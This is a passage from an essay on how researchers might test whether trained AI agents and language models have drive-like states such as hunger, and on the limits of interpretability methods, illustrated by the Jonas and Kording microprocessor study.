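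Language models can imitate patterns in human text, which makes positive results harder to interpret. People in stories stop eating when they are full, so a model could pass a test of satiation without any internal quantity that works like hunger. Imitation gives less reason to expect habituation than satiation, because writers often mention that a character is hungry or has had enough, but seldom mention that a character has stopped noticing something familiar.

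Since people are animals with drives, a language model trained on their writing could learn some of the patterns that biologists find in simpler species. Later training by reward could strengthen or replace those patterns. The animal findings may therefore still predict what a language model does, even where its behavior has different causes.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same numbers under different names. The model would manage food in one version and money in the other, with the same target and the same point penalty for exceeding it. A model guided by the stated need should stop at the target in both versions. One that imitates people might stop at the target for food but keep collecting money, because human writing describes many people who never think they have enough. A third version with an invented word would show what the model does when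 the name gives it little to imitate.

### The same behaviour from different causes

Even a model that passed all these tests might do so by a mechanism unlike any animal's. In the gene regulation part of the essay collection *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology*, Bauer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) explain that many different combinations of settings can work almost equally well. If the same holds for policies, two agents could earn nearly the same reward and respond to hunger in the same way, even though one has a common internal state and the other has separate channels.

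Looking inside the agent should help, but access alone does not guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested several neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers already understood. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its main transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

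The researchers disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, disabling any of 1,565 others had no effect, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Those 385 belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding numbers, which the games happen to use differently. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results like results from a brain might wrongly conclude that some of the 385 are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

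The wiring diagram was also misleading, because an analysis of the connections sorted the transistors into several types when the chip physically has only one. Engineers could still use the wiring to simulate the chip exactly, because they also knew how each transistor turns its inputs into an output. Researchers have the worm's wiring diagram but lack comparable knowledge of each of its neurons. They have both kinds of information for an artificial network, but could still misread what its parts do, as happened with the microprocessor.

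This problem is most serious for the shared-state prediction, which depends on finding a part of the network and changing it. Suppose that silencing one unit makes a hungry agent ignore food. The unit might hold the agent's level of hunger, but it could equally help the agent to recognise cows or turn left. Jonas and Kording expect that a transistor's apparent importance for one game would be a poor guide to its importance for others. To check a supposed hunger unit, researchers can predict its effect in situations they did not use to find it. If the unit does hold the level of hunger, raising its activity should make a full agent seek unfamiliar foods and accept more danger to reach them, without changing how well it finds its way to water.

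The slug experiments are more convincing than the transistor experiment because researchers both silenced a feeding command neuron and made it fire, and the signalled turn reversed each time. Jonas and Kording note that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Similarly, a change is easier to interpret in an agent that only has to choose between food and water than in one that is also fighting, building and exploring.

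Such methods can work on trained agents even if the agents share no mechanism with slugs. But a method that works on a slug may lead to wrong conclusions about a network. Jonas and Kording recommend first testing methods on artificial systems whose workings are already known.

Researchers could test methods for studying drives on two foraging agents built to behave alike. In one, hunger would affect food-seeking and caution through a single shared state, and in the other, through separate channels. A second team, not told which agent was which, would try to tell them apart by recording and steering their internal activity. If the team could not do so reliably, the methods would not be ready to test the shared-state prediction in an agent whose workings nobody designed.
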